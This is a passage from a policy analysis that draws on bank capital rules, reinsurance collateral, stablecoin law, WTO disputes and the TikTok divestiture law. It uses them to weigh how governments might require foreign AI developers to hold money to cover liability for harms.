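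Subsidiaries face a stricter rule. Under the Fed's 2014 regulations, a foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches must put its American subsidiaries under one local holding company. That company needs its own capital, and the parent's wealth doesn't count. The March 2026 proposal keeps this principle. The holding company must follow the capital rules "in the same manner as a bank holding company", according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). This is the second pattern of treatment, in which foreign banks need the same amount of capital as domestic banks but must hold it locally. The rule applies equally to Canadian and Chinese banks.

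The details of these rules are becoming looser. *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the operational-risk charge would be optional for banks in the Fed's two lower categories of large bank, which means many foreign banks could avoid it. The Fed also plans to raise its fixed-dollar size thresholds and adjust them every five years. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) names Deutsche Bank's American company among the biggest beneficiaries of higher thresholds. Regulators have never extended the full capital rules to branches, and *Fed dodges branch question with new foreign bank rules* (GlobalCapital) reports that the Fed avoided the question when it revised its rules for foreign banks in 2019.

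The Fed exempted the American holding companies of well-capitalised foreign banks from its capital rules until Congress ended the practice in a 2010 law. In 2012 Deutsche Bank reorganised so that its main American holding company no longer owned a bank and the new law did not apply to it. The 2014 rule prevented this by covering securities businesses as well. AI developers could similarly reorganise to avoid a capital rule that applied only to the company that trains the model, or only to the one that sells it.

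The Fed requires local capital because a parent may be unable or unwilling to send money in a crisis. Its home government may also press it to keep funds at home. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows why legal form can matter. The bank's British business had become a separate subsidiary with its own capital the year before. When the American parent failed on a Friday, British customers rushed to withdraw their money, but the subsidiary had enough value left for the Bank of England to sell it to HSBC for £1 by Monday morning. Its depositors lost nothing. The Cayman Islands business was a branch, and its depositors became ordinary creditors of the failed bank, while American authorities protected depositors in the United States.

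However, a subsidiary can meet a capital requirement and still lack cash if it has lent the money to its parent. Lehman Brothers moved its subsidiaries' spare cash to New York every night, so when it went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, its London company had a claim on the parent instead of money. A Chinese AI developer could likewise give an American subsidiary $10 billion of capital and then borrow it all back. The March proposal would penalise trades between companies in the same banking group (Clancy), but an AI rule would need something stricter, such as a ban on counting loans to the parent towards the requirement.

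A similar rule for AI developers would also need to address the subsidiary's record, because the Basel formula counts only a subsidiary's own losses. A developer with a history of accidents at home could open an American subsidiary with a clean record and qualify for a lower requirement if the rules let new firms have a multiplier below 1.

### The case against local capital

Capital that must be held in one country is hard to use in another. Suppose a developer has $30 billion and serves three countries, each of which makes it keep $10 billion there. An accident in one of them causes $25 billion of damage. The developer could pay in full if the money were in one place, but because it is divided, the victims can easily reach only $10 billion. The other two governments have a strong reason to hold on to their shares in case their own citizens need them. To cover a $25 billion accident in any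 one of the three countries, the developer would have to keep $25 billion in each, or $75 billion in total.

Keeping the extra $50 billion idle would cost $3 billion a year, again assuming that shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than the money earns. Google could bear that more easily than OpenAI. Foreign banks similarly complain that they must meet one requirement at home for the whole group and another in America for part of it, while an American bank doesn't need a separate local company to satisfy its own regulator.

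Other countries can also copy the rule. In 2019 the European Union adopted its own version, which requires foreign banking groups with at least €40 billion of assets in the EU to put their main businesses there under a European parent company. American AI developers have customers almost everywhere, so they would lose the most if each government demanded a local deposit. If ten countries each required $10 billion, a developer would have $100 billion tied up, most of what Anthropic had raised from investors by June 2026.

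How much these costs matter depends on whether the parent company would pay. If French courts would enforce an American judgment against Mistral, requiring it to hold money in New York too would add little protection for victims. The argument for a local deposit is much stronger where the home government might block payment. A regulator could recognise that difference through an equivalence determination, but it would then have to assess other countries' legal systems as well as developers' finances.

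## Reinsurers and stablecoin issuers: when foreign firms must hold more

Reinsurers are companies that insure insurers. American states once made reinsurers supervised by other countries post collateral for everything they owed, but now require none from those that pass a few financial tests and come from an approved country. By contrast, Congress in 2025 barred foreign issuers of dollar stablecoins from issuing to Americans, however much money they hold, unless the Treasury judges their home country's rules comparable.

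### Full collateral for foreign reinsurers

Suppose a hurricane leaves an American insurer owing its customers $3 billion, and a reinsurer has agreed to pay $1 billion of that. If regulators let the insurer take credit for the reinsurance, its accounts show a debt of $2 billion. Otherwise they show $3 billion, and the insurer's capital is $1 billion lower. Insurers therefore have little reason to buy reinsurance that earns no credit.

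States use credit for reinsurance rules to influence companies they cannot regulate directly. A commissioner in Ohio has no power over a reinsurer in Zurich but can tell an Ohio insurer what its contract with that reinsurer must contain, as Guy Carpenter's *US Credit for Reinsurance Requirements* (2023) explains. An AI law could similarly influence foreign developers through the American cloud companies that host their models.

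The state regulators write model laws together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Project History* (2019) describes the old model, under which an insurer got credit for reinsurance only if its reinsurer held an American licence or posted collateral for 100% of what it owed. On the $1 billion hurricane obligation, a foreign firm without a licence had to post $1 billion, while a licensed firm posted nothing. A Swiss reinsurer with the highest credit rating had to post as much as one close to failure.

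A foreign reinsurer could provide the collateral through a trust at an American bank. The trust must hold enough to cover everything the reinsurer owes American insurers, plus at least $20 million. If the reinsurer still hasn't paid a disputed claim 30 days after a final American court order, the insurer can collect from the trust. NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Regulation* (2019) also limits investments in the reinsurer's own corporate group to 5% of the trust. This prevents a parent company from borrowing most of the money back, as Lehman Brothers did with its London subsidiary's cash.

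### The ratings scale

Foreign reinsurers complained about the old rule for years. Florida relaxed its own version in 2007 and 2008, and the NAIC adopted a national plan at the end of 2008. It asked Congress to enact the plan but could not find a sponsor. New York made changes like Florida's in November 2010, and a year later the NAIC's commissioners voted unanimously for a new model, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. Under it, a foreign reinsurer's collateral would depend largely on its financial strength rating.

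| Standard & Poor's rating | Collateral required | On a $1 billion obligation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 0% | None |
| AA+ to AA− | 10% | $100 million |
| A+ or A | 20% | $200 million |
| A− | 50% | $500 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 75% | $750 million |
| BB+ or lower | 100% | $1 billion |

A reinsurer needs ratings from at least two agencies, and the lowest one is used. It also needs $250 million of capital, audited accounts (international standards are acceptable, with a reconciliation to American ones) and a home country that the state recognises as a "qualified jurisdiction". The commissioner can demand more collateral than the table shows, and must raise a reinsurer's collateral by at least one level if it pays slowly. One test is whether it has over $50 million of undisputed debts more than 90 days overdue.

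The scale requires more collateral just as a firm's finances are getting worse, a weakness that would matter for AI developers. If a reinsurer's rating falls from A to A−, its collateral on the $1 billion obligation rises from $200 million to $500 million. On the same scale, Anthropic's BB+ bond rating would put it in the bottom row despite all its cash, although bond ratings and insurers' financial strength ratings measure different things.

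The model gives a rated reinsurer a year before it has to post collateral for property claims from a recognised catastrophe, as long as it keeps paying on time. Without this delay, it might have to lock up money in a trust instead of using it to pay claims.

### No collateral for approved countries

In September 2017 the US Treasury and the US Trade Representative signed what federal law calls a covered agreement with the European Union. It removed the collateral requirement for European reinsurers that had at least $250 million of capital and met EU capital requirements. In return, American reinsurers of similar strength could do business in the EU without posting collateral or opening a local office. States had five years to comply, after which the federal government could override their rules.

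Britain got the same terms in 2018. In 2019 the NAIC rewrote its model law to match, and extended zero collateral to reinsurers from other qualified countries, then Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland. To qualify, a country had to give American reinsurers equal treatment, accept American supervision of American insurance groups and share information. According to the NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Brief* (2021), 39 American jurisdictions had adopted the new model law by mid-2021, but only 13 had adopted the detailed regulation that goes with it.

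The table shows the $1 billion obligation under each of the three versions of the rule, assuming that each foreign firm meets the capital and conduct tests.

| Reinsurer | Old rule | 2011 scale | 2019 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed American firm | None | None | None |
| German firm rated A | $1 billion | $200 million | None |
| German firm rated BBB | $1 billion | $750 million | None |
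| Firm rated A, from a country on no list | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The German firm rated BBB gained most from the 2019 change. NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, had wanted to keep the 2011 scale, which required weaker firms to post more collateral than stronger ones.

The 2019 rule still sets several conditions for the exemption. Suppose the German firm has $400 million of capital and EU rules require $350 million. Its ratio is 114%, so it passes. If it takes on more risk and the requirement rises to $450 million, the ratio drops to 89% and the firm loses its exemption. Its home supervisor must confirm the figures every year. The firm must also accept the authority of American courts, agree to pay final judgments and keep paying claims promptly. If it resists a final judgment, its contracts require it to post 100% collateral.

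### The argument from collectability

The case for asking more from foreign firms is that claims against a firm abroad are harder to collect and that some countries supervise their firms better than others. If both are true, the argument goes, the security a foreign firm posts should depend on its home country.

The first premise is often true, because an American creditor may need a foreign court to enforce an American judgment. But the difficulty of enforcement depends on where the firm keeps its assets and whether the courts there cooperate. Under the NAIC's model, states may not recognise a country that does not adequately and promptly enforce American judgments, however good its supervisors are.

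Requiring a firm to post 100% collateral after it resists a judgment is a weaker protection, because a firm that refuses to pay may also refuse to post collateral. The requirement works on reinsurers because they want to keep selling to American insurers for decades. An AI developer that has just caused a $100 billion blackout might not expect to have any American business left to protect.

The second premise is also true, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. If regulators can measure a firm's own capital and payment record, they learn little more about its ability to pay from its nationality. The quality of supervision matters mainly because American regulators rely on the home supervisor to confirm the firm's figures. It therefore makes sense to check the country's supervision first and then set the amount based on the firm, roughly as the 2011 scale did.

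Even if both premises hold, they don't show how much more a foreign firm should post. Let d be the share of a claim that victims should expect to lose when the firm is domestic, and f the share they should expect to lose when it is foreign and has posted nothing. If collateral always pays out and the rest of the claim is as risky as before, a foreign firm becomes exactly as safe as a domestic one when it posts this share of the claim:

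s = 1 − d/f

Suppose a licensed American reinsurer has a 2% chance of paying nothing on the $1 billion obligation, and a foreign one has a 4% chance. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million with the American firm and $40 million with the foreign one. If the foreign firm posts 50% collateral, or $500 million, the expected losses are equal. If its chance of not paying is 10%, it must post 80% to match the American firm. The required collateral reaches 100% only if the American firm is certain to pay. The old rule of 100% collateral therefore made a foreign reinsurer's promise safer than an American one, and the extra cost probably discouraged some foreign firms from competing.

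For frontier AI, the amount a foreign developer should post depends heavily on which domestic company it is compared with. In the power-grid attack, victims of the hypothetical American developer collect $10 billion of the $100 billion they are owed, so d is 90%. If they could collect nothing from a foreign developer, f would be 100% and the foreign developer should post 10%, or $10 billion, which would put the same amount within victims' reach. But Anthropic could probably pay the whole $100 billion, so matching Anthropic would require a foreign developer to post nearly all of it. A regulator would therefore have to choose a comparison before setting an amount.

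### Collectability or nationality?

The old rule depended on who supervised the firm selling the reinsurance, not who owned it. A foreign group could set up a licensed American company with its own capital, and that company posted no collateral. The rule also ignored differences in collectability among foreign firms. A firm from a country with reliable courts posted the same 100% collateral as one from a country whose courts ignored American judgments.

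The 2011 scale came closer to measuring collectability, and the 2017 agreement made a country's diplomatic relations matter more. An early draft of the 2019 model let each state commissioner decide whether an EU country was complying with the agreement, but the European Commission objected and the NAIC removed the provision. A commissioner now cannot take an EU country off the list while the agreement is in force. Other countries can be removed, possibly for requiring American reinsurers to open a local office, though such a requirement does not show whether their own reinsurers pay claims.

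The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, at first opposed the agreement because it did not formally recognise the American system as equivalent under EU insurance rules. Governments tend to bargain over equivalence decisions, and any decision about Chinese AI developers would probably become part of a much larger negotiation with Beijing.

The relaxation does not prove that foreign reinsurers pay claims as reliably without collateral. The NAIC's history of the model laws contains no figures on unpaid claims before or after either change. Its accreditation committee later decided that the 2011 scale had improved solvency regulation and policyholder protection, but that was the judgement of regulators who had designed the scale. The changes also applied only to new or renewed contracts and later losses, so old obligations stayed secured. Some liability claims take many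 years to settle, and the hardest test would be the failure of a large foreign reinsurer.

American insurers already report which reinsurers owe them overdue money. Researchers could use these reports to compare late payments by reinsurers from approved countries before and after the change, with licensed American firms over the same years as a comparison group. Any AI rule that relaxed financial security requirements for developers from some countries should require similar reporting from the start.

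### Stablecoins: admission first, then money

A payment stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027, requires issuers to hold reserves to back their coins. The U.S. Code's *Exception for foreign payment stablecoin issuers and reciprocity for payment stablecoins* lets a foreign issuer into the American market on four conditions.

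1. A regulator in its home country supervises it under rules that the Treasury has found comparable to the American ones.
2. It registers with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks.
3. It holds enough reserves in an American financial institution to meet the liquidity demands of its American customers, unless the two governments have agreed otherwise.
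4. Its home country is not under comprehensive American sanctions, and the Treasury has not named it a primary money-laundering concern.

Suppose a foreign issuer has $10 billion of coins in circulation, and Americans hold $2 billion of them. If officials expected every American holder to ask for their money back in a crisis, the issuer would need to hold $2 billion in the United States and could keep the other $8 billion wherever its home rules allowed. The third condition therefore doesn't require the foreign issuer to hold more in total than a domestic one.

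The first condition is much stricter than the insurance rule. A reinsurer from an unapproved country can still do business by posting 100% collateral, but an issuer from a country without comparable rules cannot. Part of the reason may be that money in an American bank protects coin holders but doesn't prevent money laundering, which worries Congress at least as much. The sanctions condition has the same purpose. AI regulators would face a similar choice about Chinese developers if they feared misuse by Beijing as well as unpaid claims.

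Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury can make a comparability finding only if every other member of the Stablecoin Certification Review Committee recommends it, so a single member can block a country.

### The rules so far

The OCC issued its final rule on 21 October 2026. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the rule covers both foreign and domestic issuers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, under the February proposal a foreign issuer would face essentially the same reporting and examinations as a domestic one, and its registration would take effect after 30 days unless the OCC rejected it. The issuer would also have to submit to American jurisdiction and open its records to the OCC, according to the trade site Finovate.

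The OCC also refused in its final rule to count deposits at uninsured American branches of foreign banks as reserves. Money in a branch could be caught up in the foreign parent's failure. A regulator that accepted cash deposits from AI developers would face the same question if a Chinese developer offered a deposit at a Chinese bank's New York branch.

In August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules on who may issue and sell stablecoins, which would apply to any coin issued or sold to a person in the United States, wherever the issuer is, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Treasury Proposes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuance, Offer, And Sale* (2026). A foreign issuer that sold to an American by accident would have a defence if it had reasonable controls. American exchanges would have to check a foreign issuer's promise to obey lawful orders before relying on it, according to National Law Review's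 *Treasury Proposes GENIUS Act Rules for Stablecoin Issuance and Sales* (2026). The Blockchain Association, an industry group, wants simpler checks and a public registry that firms could consult, according to EconoTimes' *Blockchain Association Seeks Narrower U.S. Stablecoin Rule* (2026).

Issuing stablecoins without authorisation becomes unlawful in January 2027, when the GENIUS Act takes effect. The Treasury then has until January 2028 to write the rules for judging foreign regimes, according to Finextra's *The GENIUS Act’s impact on foreign stablecoin issuers*. Unless it finishes early, a well-supervised foreign issuer could be shut out for up to a year because officials haven't settled how to assess its home country. An AI law should set the assessment procedure before the restrictions begin, or give foreign developers a temporary way to comply, such as a full local deposit.

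The Treasury has made more progress on American states, which may supervise smaller issuers if their rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. Ballard Spahr's *Treasury Issues NPRM On State Oversight Of Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reports that the Treasury proposes to compare state rules with the OCC's detailed regulations as well as the act, because the act has too little detail on capital, liquidity and how issuers should spread their reserves. The same problem would arise with a foreign country, because officials can't call its system comparable until their own rules are detailed enough to compare it with.

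### What an AI determination would need

The United States has no financial rule for frontier developers, so there is nothing yet to compare a foreign rule with. If Congress required $10 billion of liquid assets, officials deciding whether another country's rule was equivalent would have to determine whether it required a similar amount and who checked it.

A home country would then need a regulator with real power over its developers. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act puts safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them, so Mistral has a home regulator. But the act does not require developers to hold money to cover the harm they cause. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not license the companies that build them. China's regulators review AI services, largely for their content, before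 companies offer them to the public.

The tests would also have to be comparable. Insurance supervisors in Europe and America use different formulas, but both estimate how much an insurer might have to pay and compare it with the insurer's capital. The 2017 agreement could therefore treat 100% of the European requirement as roughly matching 300% of an American one. AI regulators have no accepted estimate of a developer's possible losses, so they could not convert one country's figure into another's this way. Minimum liquid-asset requirements would be much easier to compare, but they would not measure how dangerous a developer's models were.

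Finally, the home regulator would have to share information. Insurance supervisors have signed a common agreement on exchanging confidential information, and American states can rely on it. An AI regulator would need test results and incident reports as well as financial accounts. The long dispute over inspecting Chinese auditors suggests that Beijing would be slow to share these. The EU and Britain already cooperate with American regulators on insurance and could probably build on that experience.

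On this evidence, no country could receive a full determination for AI today, and the reinsurance precedent suggests that a determination would take time. American regulators first proposed recognising foreign insurance supervisors in 2007 but did not reach zero collateral until 2019, even though both American and foreign supervisors had overseen insurers for generations.

A government could act faster, and avoid judging foreign AI regulators, by requiring the same cover from every developer and accepting policies only from insurers it already trusts. A French or Chinese developer could then buy a policy from an American insurer, which could pass part of the risk to a German or Japanese reinsurer under the existing rules. Officials would have to judge only the insurer's home country. New York is well placed to try this, since its new AI office sits in the department that supervises the state's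 insurers, and that department's head chaired the task force that began drafting the 2019 changes. But insurers offer frontier developers at most a few hundred million dollars of cover, so a requirement in the billions would still need local deposits or an industry pool.

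## Customs bonds on shrimp: what trade law allows

In February 2005, US Customs began demanding much larger bonds from companies importing shrimp from Brazil, China, Ecuador, India, Thailand and Vietnam. The bonds covered money that officials feared they could not collect later, as a bond on AI developers from listed countries would. Thailand and India complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won in 2008.

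### One importer's bond, before and after

Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually the price at home. A government may impose an anti-dumping duty if dumping harms its own producers. Most governments fix the rate in advance. The United States takes a deposit when the goods arrive and works out the final duty an average of 3.3 years later (Prusa and Vermulst, *Guilt by association*, 2010). If the final duty is higher than the deposit, Customs bills the importer for the difference, but by then the importer may be unable to pay.

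Every regular importer already had to post a bond of $50,000 or 10% of the duties, taxes and fees it had paid the year before, whichever was more. Unpaid duties, which had rarely exceeded $10 million a year before 2000, still reached $130 million in 2003 and $260 million in 2004. According to GAO's *International Trade* (2006), a study by the audit office of Congress, Customs reviewed the 2003 bills and found that Chinese goods accounted for 80% of the unpaid amount, and farm and seafood products for 73%. Officials decided that food importers were a high risk because many were small, indebted and new to the business.

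US Customs chose shrimp as a test case because it was a large trade about to face anti-dumping duties. Shrimp was otherwise duty-free, so three-quarters of importers had only the minimum bond. The United States had never imposed an anti-dumping duty on shrimp, so no importer had ever defaulted on one.

The new rule raised the required bond by the duty rate times the value of a company's shrimp imports over the previous 12 months. Suppose a company imported $10 million of shrimp from Thailand in a year, at the 5.95% duty on Thai shrimp. The assumed premiums below are 5% of the bond under the old rule and 10% under the new one, as in an example by Prusa and Vermulst.

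| | Old rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash deposit on a year's imports | $595,000 | $595,000 |
| Bond | $50,000 | $645,000 |
| Yearly premium | $2,500 | $64,500 |
| Collateral for the surety company | Little or none | About $595,000 |

The deposit already covered the duty at the expected rate, so the extra bond mattered only if the final rate was higher. Customs had considered the bond premium but not the collateral that surety companies demanded once the bonds became large. The importer also had to post security for the next year's shrimp before the first year's duty was settled, so with a delay of 3.3 years, its collateral could build up to nearly $2 million. A company that bought the same amount from China, at a duty of 112.81%, would have needed a bond of about $11.3 million, more than the shrimp had cost.

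GAO found that some importers responded by having their foreign suppliers import the shrimp instead. The bond requirement then applied to companies that might have no assets Customs could collect from, which increased the risk the bond was meant to reduce. A bond on American cloud companies that host foreign AI models could have the same effect if the developers switched to selling directly from abroad.

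### Why the shrimp bond was unreasonable

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, accepted that a government may take "reasonable security" while the final duty is unknown. But officials need evidence that the duty is likely to rise enough to leave a significant sum owing, and that the importers concerned are unlikely to pay it. The amount of security must also match the likely loss.

Customs failed on the first point. In past food cases the duty rate had risen 33% of the time, stayed the same 11% of the time and fallen 56% of the time. The judges saw no credible basis for assuming that the duty on shrimp would roughly double. The duty on Indian shrimp fell from 10.17% to 0.79% by March 2009, according to antidumping.vn's *US removes protectionist anti-dumping levy* (2009).

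Prusa and Vermulst consider the evidence about default no better. Customs had no record of significant defaults on goods from India or Thailand. Chinese products accounted for 90% of all unpaid duties, and four of about 27,000 importers owed more than a third of the total. About 40% of the unpaid duties were on goods sold by new exporters, whose customers could post a bond instead of a cash deposit. The shrimp rule left that privilege in place. Congress suspended it in 2006, which Prusa and Vermulst consider a much better targeted remedy.

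Customs' fear had some basis, though. Even with the larger bond, it failed to collect nearly $68.9 million in shrimp duties, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance, which represents American shrimpers. That total does not show how much importers of Thai or Indian shrimp owed.

The United States also argued that the bond qualified for a WTO exception because it was necessary to enforce US duty laws. To judge necessity, the Appellate Body weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. It found that the bond contributed nothing, because Customs had not shown that importers were likely to owe more. Prusa and Vermulst think the bond reduced the risk of default but restricted trade too much for what it achieved.

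The Appellate Body let the general policy stand because officials could choose when to use it and might do so reasonably. Customs dropped the shrimp bond for all six countries on 1 April 2009, although only two had won a ruling. One commenter had urged Customs to assess each importer's own record and balance sheet instead of a whole sector (Federal Register, 2009). In August 2009, an American judge held in *National Fisheries Institute v. United States Bureau of Customs and Border Protection* that the bond was also unlawful under domestic law (Stanceu, 2009). He thought it arbitrary to burden only shrimp importers, and unreasonable to demand far more than the Commerce Department's estimate of the duty.

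Neither decision was based on nationality. Thailand had claimed that the bond discriminated between countries, but the first-stage panel declined to rule on that separately, according to USTR's *Measures Relating to Shrimp from Thailand*. The case shows what evidence a government needs before it asks for extra security, but leaves open whether it may ask more from some countries than from others. A regulator that demanded $15 billion from every Chinese AI developer because some Chinese companies had ignored American judgments would be repeating Customs' mistake. A requirement based on the assets DeepSeek itself keeps within reach of American courts would be easier to defend.

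### The services agreement

Shrimp are goods, but access to an AI model is probably a service. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) covers developers that provide access to American users from servers abroad and those that open an American subsidiary. Downloads of open-weight models are harder to classify because they look more like software than a service and are often free.

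Under the most-favoured-nation duty, a WTO member must treat services and suppliers from any other member at least as well as like services and suppliers from any other country. This applies to nearly all services. The Commonwealth explains that members could list exceptions when they joined the WTO. The US list has no entry for AI.

National treatment and market access are narrower. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, notes that they apply only where a country has made commitments in its schedule, a list of the services it has opened to foreigners. Countries wrote their schedules using a classification from 1991, so none of them lists AI models. The most natural heading is computer services, where the United States made broad commitments, since a user sends in data and the model processes it. A government could instead argue that a model belongs under the heading for what it produces,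 such as legal advice. Video generators might count as audiovisual services, for which the European Union made no commitments.

Judges may read a country's schedule of commitments more broadly than its drafters intended. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, the United States replied that it had never meant to open gambling to foreign companies. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that an American commitment on "other recreational services" covered gambling.

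If AI falls under computer services, Congress could more safely require a foreign developer to keep a deposit in New York than to set up an American subsidiary. GATS forbids a government to require a particular type of legal entity in a sector it has opened, but WTO members' guidelines for writing schedules do not count minimum capital requirements among the limits that market-access commitments forbid.

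Government purchasing is exempt from all three duties, so a president could require insurance only from developers selling to federal agencies without breaching them, even if the terms differed by country. Other agreements cover some government purchasing, but China has not joined the main one.

### Why bank rules have more freedom

The Federal Reserve can make large foreign banks hold capital locally partly because GATS has an exception for financial services. A government may take measures "for prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or the stability of the financial system, even if they would otherwise breach the agreement, but it may not use them as a means of avoiding its commitments.

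*Argentina – Financial Services* (DS453) tested this exception. Panama challenged extra burdens that Argentina had placed on companies from countries that did not share tax information, including rules on who could sell reinsurance. In 2015 a panel rejected Argentina's prudential defence because it saw no rational connection between the rules and the risks they were supposed to reduce. In 2016 the Appellate Body rejected Panama's argument that the exception covered only domestic regulation, and declined to limit the types of measure the exception could cover.

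To qualify, a measure must affect the supply of financial services. An AI developer sells computing, so a capital rule for developers would not qualify even if it were copied word for word from banking. A rule about which insurers may cover AI developers might qualify, because it affects the sale of insurance. A government would therefore have a better defence for rejecting policies from state-owned Chinese insurers than for requiring a larger bond from Chinese developers, provided it could connect the rejection to a real doubt about whether those insurers would pay.

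### A rule that names countries

A law that required $10 billion from most developers and $15 billion from Chinese ones would almost certainly breach the most-favoured-nation duty, whatever service category AI fell under. The duty protects only "like" services, but judges may presume likeness where origin is the only reason for the difference in treatment, as it would be here. The Appellate Body said so in the Argentine case, although it reversed the panel's finding of discrimination there because the panel had not properly established likeness.

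The government would have to rely on an exception. GATS allows measures necessary to protect life or health, or to secure compliance with other lawful rules, including safety rules. A bond that makes a developer's liability collectable could fit the second exception, which resembles the one that failed to justify the shrimp bonds. The government would need to show that the extra $5 billion matched a real difference in the chance of payment.

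The measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail. If the list included China for refusing to enforce American judgments but omitted a friendly country whose courts also refused, the defence would probably fail. Argentina ran into this problem because it had classed some countries as cooperative merely for starting talks on sharing information.

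The security exception looks more promising for a rule aimed at China, but it is narrow. A member may take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials, services that supply armed forces, or a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A rule covering a consumer chatbot would usually rely on the last of these. The United States has long maintained that each country alone decides whether the exception applies, but panels have disagreed, starting with the one that heard Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods in transit.

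| Dispute | Did the panel find a war or emergency? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia's limits on Ukrainian transit (2019) | Yes | Russia won |
| Saudi measures affecting a Qatari broadcaster (2020) | Yes | The exception covered some measures, but not the failure to prosecute piracy |
| American steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No | The United States lost and appealed |
| American origin labels for Hong Kong goods (2022) | No | The United States lost and appealed |

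In the Russian case the panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, then left Russia to judge what was necessary, as long as its measures were not implausible as a response. A panel that followed the 2022 rulings might well decide that rivalry over AI, between two governments that still trade and negotiate, was not an emergency. Even if it found one, a bond would be harder to justify than a ban, which does more against misuse by a hostile government. Saudi Arabia's defence failed on piracy because the panel saw no plausible link between its conduct and the emergency.

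If the United States lost a WTO case, the ruling might have no legal effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A panel's report does not bind the losing country while an appeal is pending, so a government that appeals can delay the result indefinitely, as the United States did with the 2022 rulings. The EU, China and other members set up a substitute appeal system in 2020, which the United States has not joined. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against a European bond that singled out Chinese developers, but the United States could prevent one against an American bond by appealing.

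### A neutral rule that falls harder on foreigners

If every developer instead had to keep $10 billion within reach of American courts, the rule would treat all countries alike, so a complaint based on the most-favoured-nation duty would be much weaker. National treatment would be harder to satisfy, because under GATS even identical treatment breaches that duty if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. Anthropic may already hold enough in American accounts, while a French developer with $15 billion in Paris would have to move two-thirds of it.

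GATS does not require a country to compensate foreigners for disadvantages inherent in being foreign, and the government could argue that holding money abroad is one of them. The French developer would reply that the rule creates the disadvantage. The outcome is uncertain, but the government would have a good defence if it accepted alternatives that protected victims equally well, such as a letter of credit from an American bank. It could also let a developer keep its money at home if it showed that its own courts would enforce an American judgment. These options would help to show that a local deposit was necessary for developers that could not use them.

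A rule that requires more security unless the home country's regulation is equivalent falls between these two cases. GATS lets a member recognise another country's licences or requirements, either by agreement or on its own initiative. The member must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to seek the same recognition, and must not use recognition to discriminate. Officials could therefore approve Britain before China if Britain's regulator met published criteria and China's did not. They could not safely refuse to consider China, or offer approval in return for concessions on something else. The reinsurance rules, which began with a special agreement for Europe and later covered other approved countries, are closer to this approach than a closed list would be.

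Digital-trade agreements add obligations towards some countries. The United States signed one with Mexico and Canada in 2018 and another with Japan in 2019. Both forbid worse treatment of digital products, such as computer programs, because of where they come from. They also restrict demands for source code as a condition of sale, with exceptions for specific investigations. This could complicate a rule that gave developers a lower bond if they let inspectors examine their software. The United States has no such agreement with China. The security exceptions in the two agreements don't list the circumstances in which they apply, so each government has much more freedom to judge its own security needs than under GATS.

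### Retaliation

A country that wins a WTO dispute may suspend trade benefits worth about as much as those it has lost. Antigua claimed $3.4 billion a year over online gambling, but arbitrators allowed it only $21 million. They let it suspend protection for American intellectual property, because a country that small could not put much pressure on the United States by blocking its services. If a bond cost Chinese developers $300 million a year in American sales, China could probably retaliate by about that amount, but only if the United States did not block the ruling with an appeal.

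A government can also withdraw a commitment legally. GATS requires it to give three months' notice and negotiate compensation. If it ignores an arbitrator's award, the affected countries may withdraw equivalent benefits from that government alone. The United States began this process for gambling in 2007 and offered other members new commitments in areas such as warehousing and postal services. Withdrawing its commitments on computer services would remove the national-treatment problem for an AI bond. A rule that named countries would still be subject to the most-favoured-nation duty, which applies regardless of a government's scheduled commitments.

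China can also retaliate without the WTO's permission. During a tariff dispute with the United States in 2025, it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so retaliation would probably fall on American companies outside AI. A bond that shut out Mistral would carry a more direct risk for American developers, because the EU could cut them off from their many customers in Europe. Since 2021, EU law has allowed countermeasures when a country that loses a WTO case blocks the ruling by appealing.

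## TikTok: what United States law allows when origin is the test

A rule that required more financial security from Chinese AI developers than from others would also have to withstand challenge in American courts, which give Congress much more freedom than the WTO's judges do. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a 2024 law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to American users. The justices relied on the danger to users' personal data, which would not justify requiring a bond.

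### How the law defined foreign control

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act restricted TikTok by regulating its American suppliers. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores from distributing the app, and hosting companies from serving it to people in the United States, unless a sale had ended Chinese control. A supplier that broke the law risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, which could reach $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

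The act named ByteDance and TikTok. It also let the president add other content-sharing apps with over a million monthly users if a "foreign adversary" controlled the company and the app threatened national security. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that first heard the case, reproduces the definition of control in its ruling, and a company can meet that definition in any of three ways.

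1. It is a foreign company with its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in a listed country. (A foreign individual who lives there also counts.)
2. Such companies or people together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly.
3. It is subject to the direction or control of someone who meets either of the first two tests.

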